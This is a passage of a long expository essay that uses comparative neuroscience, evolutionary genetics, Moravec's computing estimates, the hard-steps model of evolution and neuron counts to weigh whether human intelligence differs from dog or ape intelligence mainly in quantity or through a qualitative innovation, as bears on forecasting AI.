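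Few genes are as stable as this one. *Lineage-Specific Biology Revealed by a Finished Genome Assembly of the Mouse* gives a median identity between mice and humans of 85.3% for the coding DNA of matched genes and 88.2% for their proteins. Mice are more closely related to humans than dogs are, but humans share about 650 million more letters of ancestral DNA with dogs than with mice, because rodents have lost old DNA about two and a half times as fast. The amount of DNA two species share therefore depends partly on how quickly each loses it, which has no obvious connection with what their brains can do.

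Some groups of brain genes have changed faster in humans than in mice, but Lindblad-Toh and colleagues found that the same groups had often sped up in dogs too. Their faster change in humans is therefore weaker evidence that they explain human intelligence. This modestly supports Nagle, because it removes some of the apparent evidence that human brain genes took an unusual course.

### King and Wilson's conclusion

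King and Wilson called the genetic distance between humans and chimpanzees "probably too small to account for their substantial organismal differences". They proposed that the important changes were in *gene regulation*, the control of when, where and how strongly each gene is active. Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes, and regulation makes one cell a neuron and another a liver cell.

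They supported their view with two comparisons. Humans and chimpanzees are genetically closer to each other than some fruit fly species that look identical, as Carr (2010) summarises in *Contrasting patterns of Organismal versus Molecular Evolution*. And the genes had changed by about the same amount on both lines since the split, although the human line had changed more in body and way of life. A year earlier, Wilson and other colleagues had found a similar mismatch in frogs and mammals. Frog species look much alike and mammal species look very different from one another, but the proteins of the two groups have changed at similar rates, as Robertson (2010) recounts in *The evolution of gene regulation, the RNA universe, and the vexed questions*. Genetic distance is therefore a better guide to how long ago two species split than to how much their design has changed.

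King and Wilson made this argument fifteen years before Nagle posted his. All three started from much the same fact, that the DNA distance is small. Nagle took this to mean that there had been little new design, while King and Wilson thought a few of the changes had very large effects. Minsky expected small but critical differences, which is close to King and Wilson's view.

Carroll (2005), in *Evolution at Two Levels*, points out that King and Wilson's hypothesis rested entirely on negative data. They had shown that protein differences seemed too small to explain how humans and chimpanzees differ, but they had not found a regulatory change that explained it. Biologists later found such changes in other animals. Some populations of stickleback fish have lost most of their pelvic fins because the gene *Pitx1* is no longer active in the tissue that would have formed them, although the protein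 it encodes is unchanged. Carroll argues that evolution should often proceed this way because many genes have several functions. A change to the protein can disrupt all of them, while a change to one of the DNA sequences that control where the gene is active affects only one part of the body.

He applies the same reasoning to *FOXP2*, a gene whose mutations cause a speech and language disorder. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee's by only two amino acids, and researchers wondered whether those two changes helped make speech possible. But the gene spans 267,000 letters, so more than 2,000 other letters probably differ, and some of them may affect how the gene is regulated. In birds, the FOXP2 protein shows no consistent difference between species that learn songs and species that don't, but song learners such as the zebra finch make more of it in a brain area they need for learning.

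Dog breeds also show that a few genetic changes can have large effects. *The canine genome* (2005) notes that breeds differ more than 40-fold in size, although dogs as a whole have about as much genetic variation as humans, roughly 8 differences per 10,000 DNA letters. But size and shape are easier to alter than reasoning, and breeding has not produced dogs that can talk.

Even if King and Wilson were right about regulation, that would not settle whether Nagle or Minsky is right. One regulatory change could keep brain cells dividing for longer, which adds more of the same tissue. Another could turn on a gene in cells that never used it before and cause them to form a new connection. Both would be tiny changes in DNA, but only the second would create a qualitative difference between brains. To tell them apart, biologists have to put human DNA into other animals, or remove it from human cells,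 and see what happens.

### Changes that add neurons

In the embryo, cortical neurons come from *progenitor* cells, which can either divide to make more progenitors or produce neurons. Because the number of progenitors grows by doubling, small changes in timing have large effects. Suppose progenitors double every 12 hours for six days, which gives 12 rounds. If they doubled every 11 hours instead, they would complete about 13 rounds and end up roughly twice as numerous.

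Only humans have the gene *ARHGAP11B*, which began as an accidental partial copy of an older gene. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues in Dresden found it active in the progenitor cells of the human fetal cortex. When they put it into mouse embryos, the embryos made more *basal progenitors*, which are scarce in mice and plentiful in humans. In some of the embryos, the normally smooth cortex began to fold. A year later the group traced the effect to a change of a single DNA letter, from C to G, which causes cells to cut 55 letters out of the gene's message and gives the protein a new tail. A version of the gene without this mutation did not increase the number of basal progenitors.

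Later experiments extended the result to animals with brains more like ours. In ferrets, the gene increased the number of basal progenitors and lengthened the period in which they produced neurons. Marmoset fetuses with the gene had a larger and more folded cortex, with extra neurons in its upper layers. The researchers ended those pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows what abilities the animals would have had. Adult mice with the gene had a larger neocortex and more flexible memory, but this is still far from a human ability.

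*NOTCH2NL* also came from a partial duplication. The older gene belongs to a signalling system that keeps progenitors in the progenitor state. Chimpanzees and gorillas have broken copies, while humans have working ones that strengthen the signal. In 2018 teams in California and Brussels tested the human copies in cultured cells and in *organoids*, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. When the Californian team removed the genes from human cells, the progenitors turned into neurons too early. Adding a human copy to mouse organoids delayed this change. The delay lets progenitors multiply for longer, so they can produce more neurons.

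These are new genes rather than new switches for old ones, so they don't quite fit King and Wilson's proposal. *Human accelerated regions* fit it better. These are stretches of DNA that hardly changed during mammalian evolution and then changed quickly in humans. Most of them encode no protein. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (Franchini and Pollard, 2015) counts nearly 2,700 of them and examines in detail an experiment by Boyd and colleagues on one called HARE5.

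Boyd's team first narrowed the list to 106 regions with chemical signs of being *enhancers*, switches that raise the activity of a gene, in developing brain tissue. They picked six near genes involved in building the cortex, and three of these proved active in the cortex of mouse embryos. HARE5 was the most consistent. Its human version contains ten letters found only in humans. The experiment then had three steps:

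1. The team attached either the human or the chimpanzee version to a gene that turns cells blue. Ten days into development, the human version switched on the colour more strongly and over more of the cortex.
2. They looked for the gene that HARE5 normally controls. In mouse cortex, though not in liver, the enhancer was in physical contact with the start of *Fzd8*, which helps cells respond to growth signals.
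3. They made mice in which one version or the other drove an extra copy of *Fzd8*. With the human version, progenitors divided faster and the cortex grew larger.

Franchini and Pollard list several weaknesses in the study by Boyd's team. The team had added extra genes to the mice instead of replacing the mouse enhancer, and the two groups of mice might have received different numbers of copies. The chimpanzee version has six changes of its own, so the difference might come from changes in the chimpanzee line. Nobody had measured whether *FZD8* is more active in human brains, or studied the mice as adults.

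In 2025 Debra Silver's laboratory at Duke University, where Boyd had worked, addressed much of this. The team replaced the mouse enhancer with the human one, and the mice still grew a larger neocortex with more neurons. Different areas of their cortex also worked more independently of one another. In human and chimpanzee cells, four of the human DNA letters accounted for the enhancer's stronger activity. The edit contained no instructions for the greater independence between areas, which seems to have followed from the change in growth, much as Nagle's argument would require.

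HARE5 is not typical of accelerated regions. Franchini and Pollard tabulate ten that behave differently from their chimpanzee counterparts in laboratory tests. Seven of these may affect the brain, and the others the limbs or eyes. Four of the ten gained activity in humans, four lost it, one did both, and one changed the shape of an RNA molecule. Some of the rapid change may not come from natural selection. One region active in the developing limb has a pattern of mutations that fits *biased gene conversion* better than selection. In this process, DNA repair favours certain letters whether or not they are useful.

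### Changes in how neurons connect and mature

*SRGAP2C*, another partial duplicate, affects the connections between neurons more than the number of neurons. Its shortened protein interferes with the original gene's protein, which in mouse neurons slows the maturation of synapses and increases their number. Schmidt and Polleux (2022), in *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, report from their own laboratory's work that mice with a human-specific gene of this kind had altered cortical circuits, responded differently to stimuli and learned better.

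Human cortex differs from that of other species as one would expect if such genes mattered. A pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of a mouse's cortex has about 7,000 excitatory synapses and more than 1,000 inhibitory ones, and a human one has perhaps three or four times as many in total. Mice are a poor standard for human uniqueness, but Schmidt and Polleux also cite comparisons with chimpanzees. Human *dendrites*, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, are longer and fork more often than a chimpanzee's, and they have up to 40% more synapses on the same kind of branch segment.

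Human synapses take longer to mature too. In macaques the density of synapses on these neurons peaks at around three months of age, and in chimpanzees at three to five years. Both species reach adult levels by the end of adolescence, whereas humans go on removing surplus synapses into their twenties. This difference is quantitative, since all three species build too many synapses and then prune them. But a longer schedule gives experience more time to affect which connections survive, so a change in timing might greatly affect what the adult brain has learned.

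The evidence about brain development before birth is much thinner. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity of the human brain* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) proposes that much of the evolutionary change in the human brain took place in the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the growing cortex where incoming fibres wait for months before moving to their final targets. In the middle of pregnancy, the subplate is about four times as thick as the future cortex above it. It lasts especially long under the areas that combine information from several senses. But when the paper was written, nobody had microscopic data on the cortex of great apes before birth, so a chimpanzee fetus might have a very similar subplate.

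The most surprising claim about human neurons is that a single dendrite can compute *exclusive or*: it responds if input A or input B arrives, but not if both do. A stronger input normally makes a neuron more likely to respond, but Albert Gidon and colleagues found that some dendrites in the upper layers of human cortex respond best to an input of a particular strength and less to stronger ones. Part of one cell therefore seems able to solve the simplest case of a problem from *Perceptrons* that a single-layer network cannot solve.

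There are good reasons to be cautious about seeing this as the kind of difference Minsky predicted, a new operation inside tissue that looks ordinary. Most electrical recordings of human neurons come from tissue that surgeons removed from patients, and researchers have mainly compared them with recordings from mice and rats. The dendritic response might therefore be common to primates, or to animals with thick cortices. A circuit of several simpler neurons can also do the same job, so a brain without such dendrites would not necessarily lack the operation.

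Some other differences may be ways of coping with size. The human cortex is thicker than a mouse's, and signals fade as they travel down long dendrites. In the upper layers, extra ion channels and cell membranes that need less charge help signals reach the cell body. Neurons in a deeper layer have instead become more divided. Their distant branches are electrically rather isolated and may process their inputs separately. So enlarging a brain can force changes in its components, and making every part of a mouse neuron bigger would produce a worse neuron.

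In a wider review of mammals, Mahon finds that most large-brained species have long dendrites and dense synapses. Elephant neurons have about the same total dendrite length as human neurons, but fewer branches. However, when Mohan and colleagues traced the complete dendrites of 91 human neurons and sorted them by shape alongside neurons from other species, macaque neurons grouped with mouse neurons, while most human neurons formed a separate group. A macaque's brain is many times larger than a mouse's but much smaller than a human's, so the grouping doesn't rule out an effect of brain size. Equivalent reconstructions from chimpanzees and gorillas would be a better test.

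### The same kinds of cells, with different genes active

Biologists counting dendrites could overlook a type of cell that only humans have. They can now search for one by measuring which genes are active in thousands of single cells and grouping the cells by the pattern. In 2019 Rebecca Hodge and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Brain Science did this for part of the human temporal lobe and found 75 cell types, most of which had a recognisable counterpart in the mouse. But matching types often differed in their proportions, position among the layers of the cortex, shape and gene activity, including the activity of genes for receptors of the chemical messenger serotonin. A drug or a natural signal might therefore act on different cells in the two species.

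In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared the same part of the cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets, using more than 570,000 cell nuclei. Humans and the other apes had largely the same cell types. Only a few hundred genes were active in a pattern specific to humans, and many of these affect how synapses form and work. But gene activity in human neurons had changed unusually fast. Chimpanzee neurons were more like gorilla neurons than human ones in this respect, although chimpanzees are more closely related to humans.

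This evidence is mixed for the 1990 dispute. An engineer who had copied every cell type in a chimpanzee's cortex would apparently need to invent very few more for a human one, which supports Nagle. But the differences are concentrated at the synapse, where a small change can affect how long a signal lasts or which connections grow stronger, and Minsky's short-term store might depend on these details. Cell atlases cannot settle the question because they record which genes are active, not what the circuit does. No one has connected any of the human-specific genes described here with the ability to keep a tree of subgoals in mind.

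### How much DNA distance can tell an engineer

The DNA distance between two species limits how long the instructions for the difference between their brains can be. If the human and chimpanzee lines changed about equally, some 17 million of the 35 million single-letter differences between them arose on the human side. A compressed list of those changes would fit in a few tens of megabytes, and most of them would have no effect. Duplications and other rearrangements would make the list longer, but many of these repeat DNA already present. The changes that turned the brain of an ape-like ancestor into a human one must be in this list. The limit is looser for dogs, because their line separated from ours much earlier and most of the changes since then have nothing to do with intelligence.

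The limit applies only to someone who already has the ancestor. The crucial letter in *ARHGAP11B* is useless without an embryo whose progenitor cells respond to the protein, just as a correction to a recipe is useless without the recipe. The list of genetic changes also wouldn't help a team whose dog-level machine works differently from a dog.

A short list of changes can also be very hard to find. Someone who knows that a password has eight characters still has to try an enormous number of combinations. Biologists have had both the human and chimpanzee genomes since 2005 but have worked out the effects of only a handful of the differences. An AI developer has no such list and would have to discover the equivalent changes by theory or experiment. The evolutionary changes arose through trial and error in whole animals, and the fossil record gives a rough idea of how long that took.

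## What the evolutionary timetable says about difficulty

Life on Earth is about 3.5 billion years old. The first mammals appeared after 94% of that time had passed, and the human and chimpanzee lines split after 99.8%. Nagle presumably had figures like these in mind when he cited the evolutionary timetable. If evolution took billions of years to produce a mammal and only a few million to turn an ape into a human, the last step looks easier than what came before.

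| Event | Years ago (approximate) | Share of life's history already over | Share of vertebrate history already over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vertebrates | 520 million | 85% | 0% |
| First mammals | 225 million | 94% | 57% |
| Dog and human lines part | 90 million | 97% | 83% |
| Human and chimpanzee lines part | 7 million | 99.8% | 99% |

The last column leaves out nearly three billion years before vertebrates existed, most of them without animals of any kind. Brains can't have been evolving in that time, so the figure of 94% greatly exaggerates how long the mammal brain took to evolve. The figure for the split from chimpanzees hardly changes.

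### Two arguments from robotics

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks, whose work on robot locomotion Nagle had mentioned, noted that single cells arose 3.5 billion years ago and fish about 550 million years ago, while writing is about 5,000 years old and expert knowledge only a few centuries old. He inferred that language, problem solving and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He therefore wanted AI researchers to build complete, simple creatures that worked in real rooms and then add abilities in layers. He saw little value in reasoning programs that worked only in simplified worlds.

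Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a similar argument in *Robots That Rove* (1984). He estimated that evolution had spent a billion years on the senses and muscle control and perhaps a million on common-sense reasoning. Abstract thought, he wrote, was a few thousand years old and "little more than a parlor trick". Moravec knew from his earlier research how hard the older abilities were to reproduce. His robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross a room, while an average computer could add numbers a million times faster than a person.

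He attributed the contrast to differences in efficiency. Evolution has had time to organise the circuits for vision very well, whereas people do arithmetic with circuits that evolved for other purposes. He estimated that one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding machine, could add a thousand numbers a second.

This explains why computers overtook people at arithmetic so early, but it implies less than Brooks's argument does. A recent ability may be easy for a machine to match because humans are still bad at it. That doesn't mean a creature with good senses and muscle control needs little extra machinery to acquire it, since wolves and their ancestors have had both for tens of millions of years and still can't add a column of figures.

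### Moravec's ladder of animals

Moravec turned his argument into forecasts by estimating how much computing a nervous system does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

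This was a hundred times his first estimate. The table combines the history he gave in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) with his 1984 and 1998 forecasts.

| Date of estimate | Operations a second to match a human brain | When machines would manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| 1984 | About 1 trillion | In about twenty years |
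| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | 2020 to 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | The 2020s, in a $1,000 computer |

The figure could be far too low. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) counted signals at synapses instead and got an upper estimate a thousand times higher. Moravec's supervisor, John McCarthy, thought the whole approach was mistaken because existing computers were already fast enough and AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

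In a 1997 interview with the American television series NOVA, which a reader reposted on Usenet as *Robot Evolution* (2006), Moravec also described four generations of robots about a decade apart. The first, in about 2010, would be comparable to a small lizard and would follow its programs rigidly. The second, in about 2020, would be like a small mammal, and its owner could train it much like a dog. The third would resemble a monkey and rehearse its actions in a simulated world before trying them. The fourth would combine that simulator with a powerful reasoning program and equal or surpass a human.

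He later assigned these generations 5,000, 100,000, 5 million and 100 million MIPS. The last step, from monkey to human, therefore requires only a twentyfold increase in computing power. Moravec thought computers in the late 1990s were doubling in power every year, and at that rate the increase would take less than five years. This is Nagle's argument with numbers, although Moravec allowed a decade for the step because people also had to write the software.

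The hardware arrived roughly on time. Bostrom used Moravec's figure to predict that the best supercomputers would match a brain between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion operations a second in 2005. Grace (2015) checked Moravec's curve of falling prices and found that computing cost about three times what the curve implied, a small miss after 18 years. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, on sale since 2025 for $1,999, does about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. But it has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of what Moravec estimated a brain holds.

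But machines didn't acquire abilities in the order of the ladder. Moravec expected conversation to arrive with monkey-like robots in about 2030, yet language models were conversing fluently by 2022, before any robot had the full range of abilities of a small mammal. Another of his metaphors fits better. It compares computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks.

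Reasoning comes last on the ladder, which orders abilities by when they evolved, but first in the flood, which starts with the abilities people are worst at. Machines have mostly gained abilities in the flood's order. This supports Brooks's view that moving and sensing are hard, but not his view that reasoning has to be built on top of them.

### Dogs are cousins

The timetable contains no interval from dog to human, because no human ancestor was a dog. The lines leading to dogs and humans split about 90 million years ago. Whales belong to the same large branch of mammals as dogs, and Moravec described the last common ancestor of whales and humans as a primitive rat-like animal. Dogs and humans both evolved from such an animal over the same 90 million years, so if elapsed time measured difficulty, a dog would be as difficult to produce as a human.

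A defender of Nagle could replace the dog with whichever human ancestor first had about a dog's abilities. Suppose this was a monkey-like primate living 40 million years ago. Only about 1% of life's history would then remain for human-level intelligence to evolve, so the argument would still hold. But nobody can test an extinct primate, so the date is a guess, and the primate's brain may not have resembled a dog's. Moravec's lizard, mouse and monkey raise the same problem, since all three are living species that have long evolved separately from humans.

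### Why elapsed time is a poor measure

Even on the human line, the time a change takes depends on more than how complicated it is. Population genetics has a rough formula for the average time until a particular helpful mutation arises that goes on to spread to every member of a species. A population of *N* animals carries 2*N* copies of its DNA. Suppose the mutation has a chance *u* of arising in each copy per generation and gives its carriers a reproductive advantage *s*. Even helpful mutations usually die out by luck, and this one survives with a probability of about 2*s*. The average time is therefore about 1/(4*Nus*) generations.

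Suppose the mutation rate *u* is one in 100 million, which is typical for a single DNA letter, and the selective advantage *s* is 1%. In a population of 10,000 apes with a generation of 25 years, the wait for a particular change to one letter is 250,000 generations, or more than 6 million years. In a population of a million mouse-like animals that breed once a year, the wait for the same change is 2,500 years.

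In real species, many different changes can help and several can spread at once, so evolution doesn't depend on one particular DNA letter changing. Still, the formula shows how few chances human ancestors had. They lived in small populations and reproduced slowly, and 7 million years is only about 280,000 of their generations. This supports Nagle's argument, since it suggests that selection favoured a modest number of new changes.

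How long an ability takes to evolve depends on how much it benefits the animal, as well as on how difficult it is to build. If a larger brain doesn't help an animal find food or raise young enough to make up for the extra energy it uses, selection will remove it, however simple the mutation behind it. Bigger brains might therefore have taken a long time to evolve only because few animals had any use for them. Strong selection has the opposite effect. Breeders have produced the enormous range of dog sizes in a few thousand years, but that speed doesn't show that Great Danes are easier to design than bacteria.

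### Observers only see the successes

A more basic objection is that people can study evolution closely on only one planet, and they could only have arisen on a planet where evolution had produced intelligent life. Observers will always find that evolution succeeded in producing intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails on nearly every similar one. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that arguments from human evolution to the feasibility of AI had ignored this.

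The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, worked out what such a history would look like. In his example, somebody has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. With no time limit, the locks would take an average of 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. Only about one person in 10,000 opens all five within the hour. Those who succeed spend an average of 35 seconds on the first lock, four and a half minutes on the second, 12 minutes on the third and about 14 minutes on each of the last two, with about 14 minutes left over.

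The easy locks take about their usual time, but a successful lock-picker can't tell from how long each one took that the fifth lock was ten times as hard as the fourth, because anyone who needed the expected 100 hours ran out of time.

The physicist Brandon Carter had applied this reasoning to human origins in 1983, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) summarises his argument. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, humans should have appeared when the Earth was younger. Carter saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the life of a star, so it would be a strange coincidence if intelligent life usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. He concluded that it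 usually takes far longer, so most planets run out of time, and on the few where intelligent life does evolve, it tends to appear late.

Carter called the improbable steps on the way *hard steps*, which his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. In 1983 he proposed only two, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Mills and colleagues take the second to mean some change in the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage. On that reading, Carter counted the step that Nagle considered small as a hard step, like the origin of the genetic code.

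### How many hard steps could there be?

The mathematics of hard steps also limits how many of them can fit into a short period. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* puts the Earth's habitable lifetime at about five billion years, of which one billion remains. A series of *n* hard steps divides this lifetime into *n* + 1 intervals of equal average length, the last being the time that remains after the final step. A remaining billion years therefore suggests about four hard steps.

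With four hard steps, the chance that a given interval covers less than a fraction *x* of the total is 1 − (1 − *x*)⁴. The 90 million years since the dog and human lines split are 1.8% of five billion, which gives a chance of about 7%. So two successive hard steps probably didn't both fall within that period, and a long series of them is even less likely. This part of the timetable argument holds despite the objection, so engineers probably don't have to reproduce dozens of very improbable inventions to get from an early mammal to a human. There could still have been one such invention, which is all Minsky's argument requires.

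The 7 million years since the human line split from that of chimpanzees could still include one hard step, because the wait for a hard step begins when the previous one is complete, which may have been hundreds of millions of years earlier. Many kinds of animal might have taken the step during that time and didn't. The split from chimpanzees matters here only because they are among humans' closest surviving relatives. The interval would look much shorter if Neanderthals were still alive, and longer if all other apes had died out, but the step would be just as hard.

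Carter's terms can also mislead an engineer. He calls a step "easy" if evolution would probably take it within a few billion years, so an easy step could still require an average wait of 100 million years and a vast number of failed attempts.

The selection effect has less influence on evidence from other clever animals. Human existence doesn't depend on octopuses being able to open containers of food, so observers weren't bound to find that they can. Shulman argues in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants reached their intelligence fairly easily from an ancestor resembling a flatworm. He sees three explanations. Human-level intelligence may also evolve fairly easily, or the step to it from the level of a chimpanzee or a crow may be hard. The third is that the common ancestor was itself a stroke of luck, with a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Independent evolution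 would then make the later steps look easy only because every clever animal inherited that nervous system.

Some philosophers answer the selection objection by treating our existence as evidence. According to the *self-indication assumption*, a theory gains support if it makes your existence more likely. Universes in which intelligence evolves easily contain more observers, so under this assumption your existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But the assumption also favours any theory that fills the universe with people, which many find absurd. To avoid this, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, multiply the probability that somebody with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you are that person out of all the observers there are. A larger population raises the first probability and lowers the second. Under their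 method, life could still be very rare even though it started early on Earth.

### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues reject Carter's premise that the Earth was habitable for humans all along. They calculate that people need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen, and that the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for about 400 million years. Humans could not have lived here for the first 91% of the Earth's history, however quickly evolution worked. Open fires need even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level.

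This weakens Brooks's inference as much as Carter's. Part of the time before the first fish was a wait for photosynthetic microbes to add oxygen to the air, and that wait is not evidence of how hard it is to build a creature that moves and senses. However, oxygen cannot explain the delay that matters most for the comparison with dogs, because mammals have had enough of it for their whole history and none of them built a civilisation for more than 200 million years.

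Mills and colleagues also doubt that a step must be improbable because it happened only once. Earlier examples may have died out without leaving a trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired their own photosynthetic parts directly from bacteria only once, in an ancestor of algae and plants, but then recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out early, biologists would not know about them. The first lineage to succeed may also block later ones by occupying all the available space, as humans may have done to Neanderthals.

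Mills and colleagues apply the same reasoning to intelligence, noting that wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes all follow another's gaze and that several kinds of animal use tools. They regard most cognitive differences between species as matters of degree, which is close to Nagle's position. But listing the ingredients that animals share doesn't show how difficult it was to combine them, and competition from humans can't explain why no other species succeeded before humans existed. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

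Researchers haven't settled the matter. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still treats symbolic language as a bottleneck alongside the genetic code, much as Carter did. But *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that the criticism has reduced the impact of Hanson and others' model of expanding alien civilisations, which assumes hard steps.

Hanson's blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?* responds to an early version of Mills and colleagues' paper. He grants that each great change might have waited for the right conditions, but objects that this doesn't explain their spacing. The five most popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and about a billion years remain before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Hard steps would produce that pattern, while environmental changes would do so only by coincidence.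 The evidence is only suggestive, since it rests on five events that researchers chose partly because they looked important.

Hanson's post also distinguishes processes that just need time from searches that may fail for a long time before they succeed. If human intelligence came from enlarging an existing brain, it was mostly the first kind, and an engineer could copy it by adding hardware. A new way of managing goals might have required a search. We can't tell from dates alone which happened, but anatomists can at least measure the enlargement by counting neurons.

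## Neuron counts in dogs, apes and humans

A dog's cerebral cortex contains about half a billion neurons and a human's about 16 billion, roughly 30 times as many. This ratio is the most direct measure of the quantitative difference Nagle had in mind, but he couldn't have looked it up in 1990 because researchers had no quick way to count all the neurons in a large brain. The "cortex" in most of these counts is mainly neocortex but also includes the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and a few other evolutionarily old parts.

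### Dissolving a brain to count it

Anatomists traditionally counted neurons in thin slices of tissue and scaled the counts up to the whole brain. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* explains that they could count a nucleus twice if it was split between two slices. The result also depended on where they took their samples, which probably affected Rockel and colleagues' counts.

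In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent avoided both problems with the liquid method that Collins and colleagues later used on primate cortex. They called it the *isotropic fractionator*, "isotropic" meaning the same throughout. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, used it on eight species of carnivore:

1. They preserved each brain, cut it into its main parts and weighed them.
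2. They ground each part in detergent until no particles were visible. This destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact, and nearly every brain cell has exactly one nucleus.
3. They added a dye that makes DNA glow, topped up the liquid to a known volume and shook it to spread the nuclei evenly.
4. They counted the nuclei in about four tiny droplets under a microscope and multiplied up to the whole volume.
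5. They added an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei to see what share belonged to neurons.

This gave about 3.9 billion cells in the dogs' cortex, of which 13% were neurons. Counts from different droplets usually agree to within 10%, but the liquid preserves no information about how the neurons were connected.

Researchers in this field now mostly use neuron counts instead of brain weight, because weight depends on both the number of cells and their size. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compare brain tissue to a bowl of peaches. If the peaches are larger, fewer fit in the bowl, so you can work out their average size by counting the stones. The other cells in the brain differ little in size between species, so a low density of neurons means that the neurons, including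 all their branches, are large.

Researchers had also tried correcting brain weight for body weight. The *encephalisation quotient* divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body, and humans score highest, at 7 or 8. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) point out in *The elephant brain in numbers* that the African elephant scores only 1.3, about the same as a squirrel. Capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, although the apes are more flexible and capable.

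### Dogs and other carnivores

These are Jardim-Messeder and colleagues' counts for six of their species, with the usual human figures for comparison:

| Species | Brains counted | Weight of cortex | Neurons in cortex | Neurons in whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 24 g | 250 million | 1.2 billion |
| Raccoon | 2 | 24 g | 438 million | 2.1 billion |
| Dog | 2 | 65 g | 528 million | 2.3 billion |
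| Striped hyena | 1 | 67 g | 495 million | 3.9 billion |
| Lion | 1 | 140 g | 545 million | 4.7 billion |
| Brown bear | 1 | 222 g | 251 million | 9.6 billion |
| Human | 4 | 1,233 g | 16 billion | 86 billion |

The dog figure is the average for two pets whose brains were donated by their owners. A mixed-breed dog weighing 7 kilograms had 429 million cortical neurons, and a golden retriever weighing 32 kilograms had 627 million, more than any other animal in the study. The retriever's cortex was almost twice as heavy as the small dog's but had only 46% more neurons. Two animals can hardly represent a species that varies so much in size. The team also counted only half of each brain and doubled the result, though this probably matters less.

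A heavier cortex doesn't always have more neurons. A bear's cortex weighs more than three times as much as a dog's but has only about as many neurons as a cat's. It is also unusually thin for its area, so the team suggests that bears lose neurons after the cortex has grown, perhaps because a large hunting animal can't find enough energy to keep them. They suspect a similar energy limit in lions.

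If the number of cortical neurons determines ability, dogs should be more capable than cats and about equal to raccoons, and bears should do poorly. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues make the prediction about cats but admit that it remains largely a matter of opinion until somebody tests the species side by side. In a 2016 study, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave zoo carnivores a latched metal box with food inside, and the bear family succeeded most often. That result conflicts with the prediction about bears, but bears are strong and good with their paws, so the box may be a poor test of intelligence, and the neuron count comes from a single bear.

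### How certain is the ratio?

The estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that four brains are too few to justify such a precise number. Their average was 86.1 billion and their standard deviation 8.1 billion, so the standard error of the average is 8.1 divided by the square root of 4, or about 4 billion. With only four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average among men extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction, from about 73 to 99 billion.

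Lent's group later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely's range of 61 to 99 billion combines the two intervals. The men's brains were heavier, and scaling up the women's average in proportion would raise it to 79 billion. But among the five women, the heavier brains did not have more neurons, so Goriely doesn't accept brain weight as the explanation for the women's lower count. Age or an unnoticed difference in laboratory procedure might also explain it.

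The cortical neuron count matters more than the total for a comparison with dogs, and it is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) lists a newer study that used the fractionator on 43 people and found an average of 10.2 billion cortical neurons, with a range of 7.2 to 14.4 billion. By that average, humans have 19 times as many cortical neurons as the average dog, rather than 30 times. Stereology, which counts neurons in carefully sampled slices, gives higher numbers. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports about 19 billion for women and 23 billion for men in the neocortex alone.

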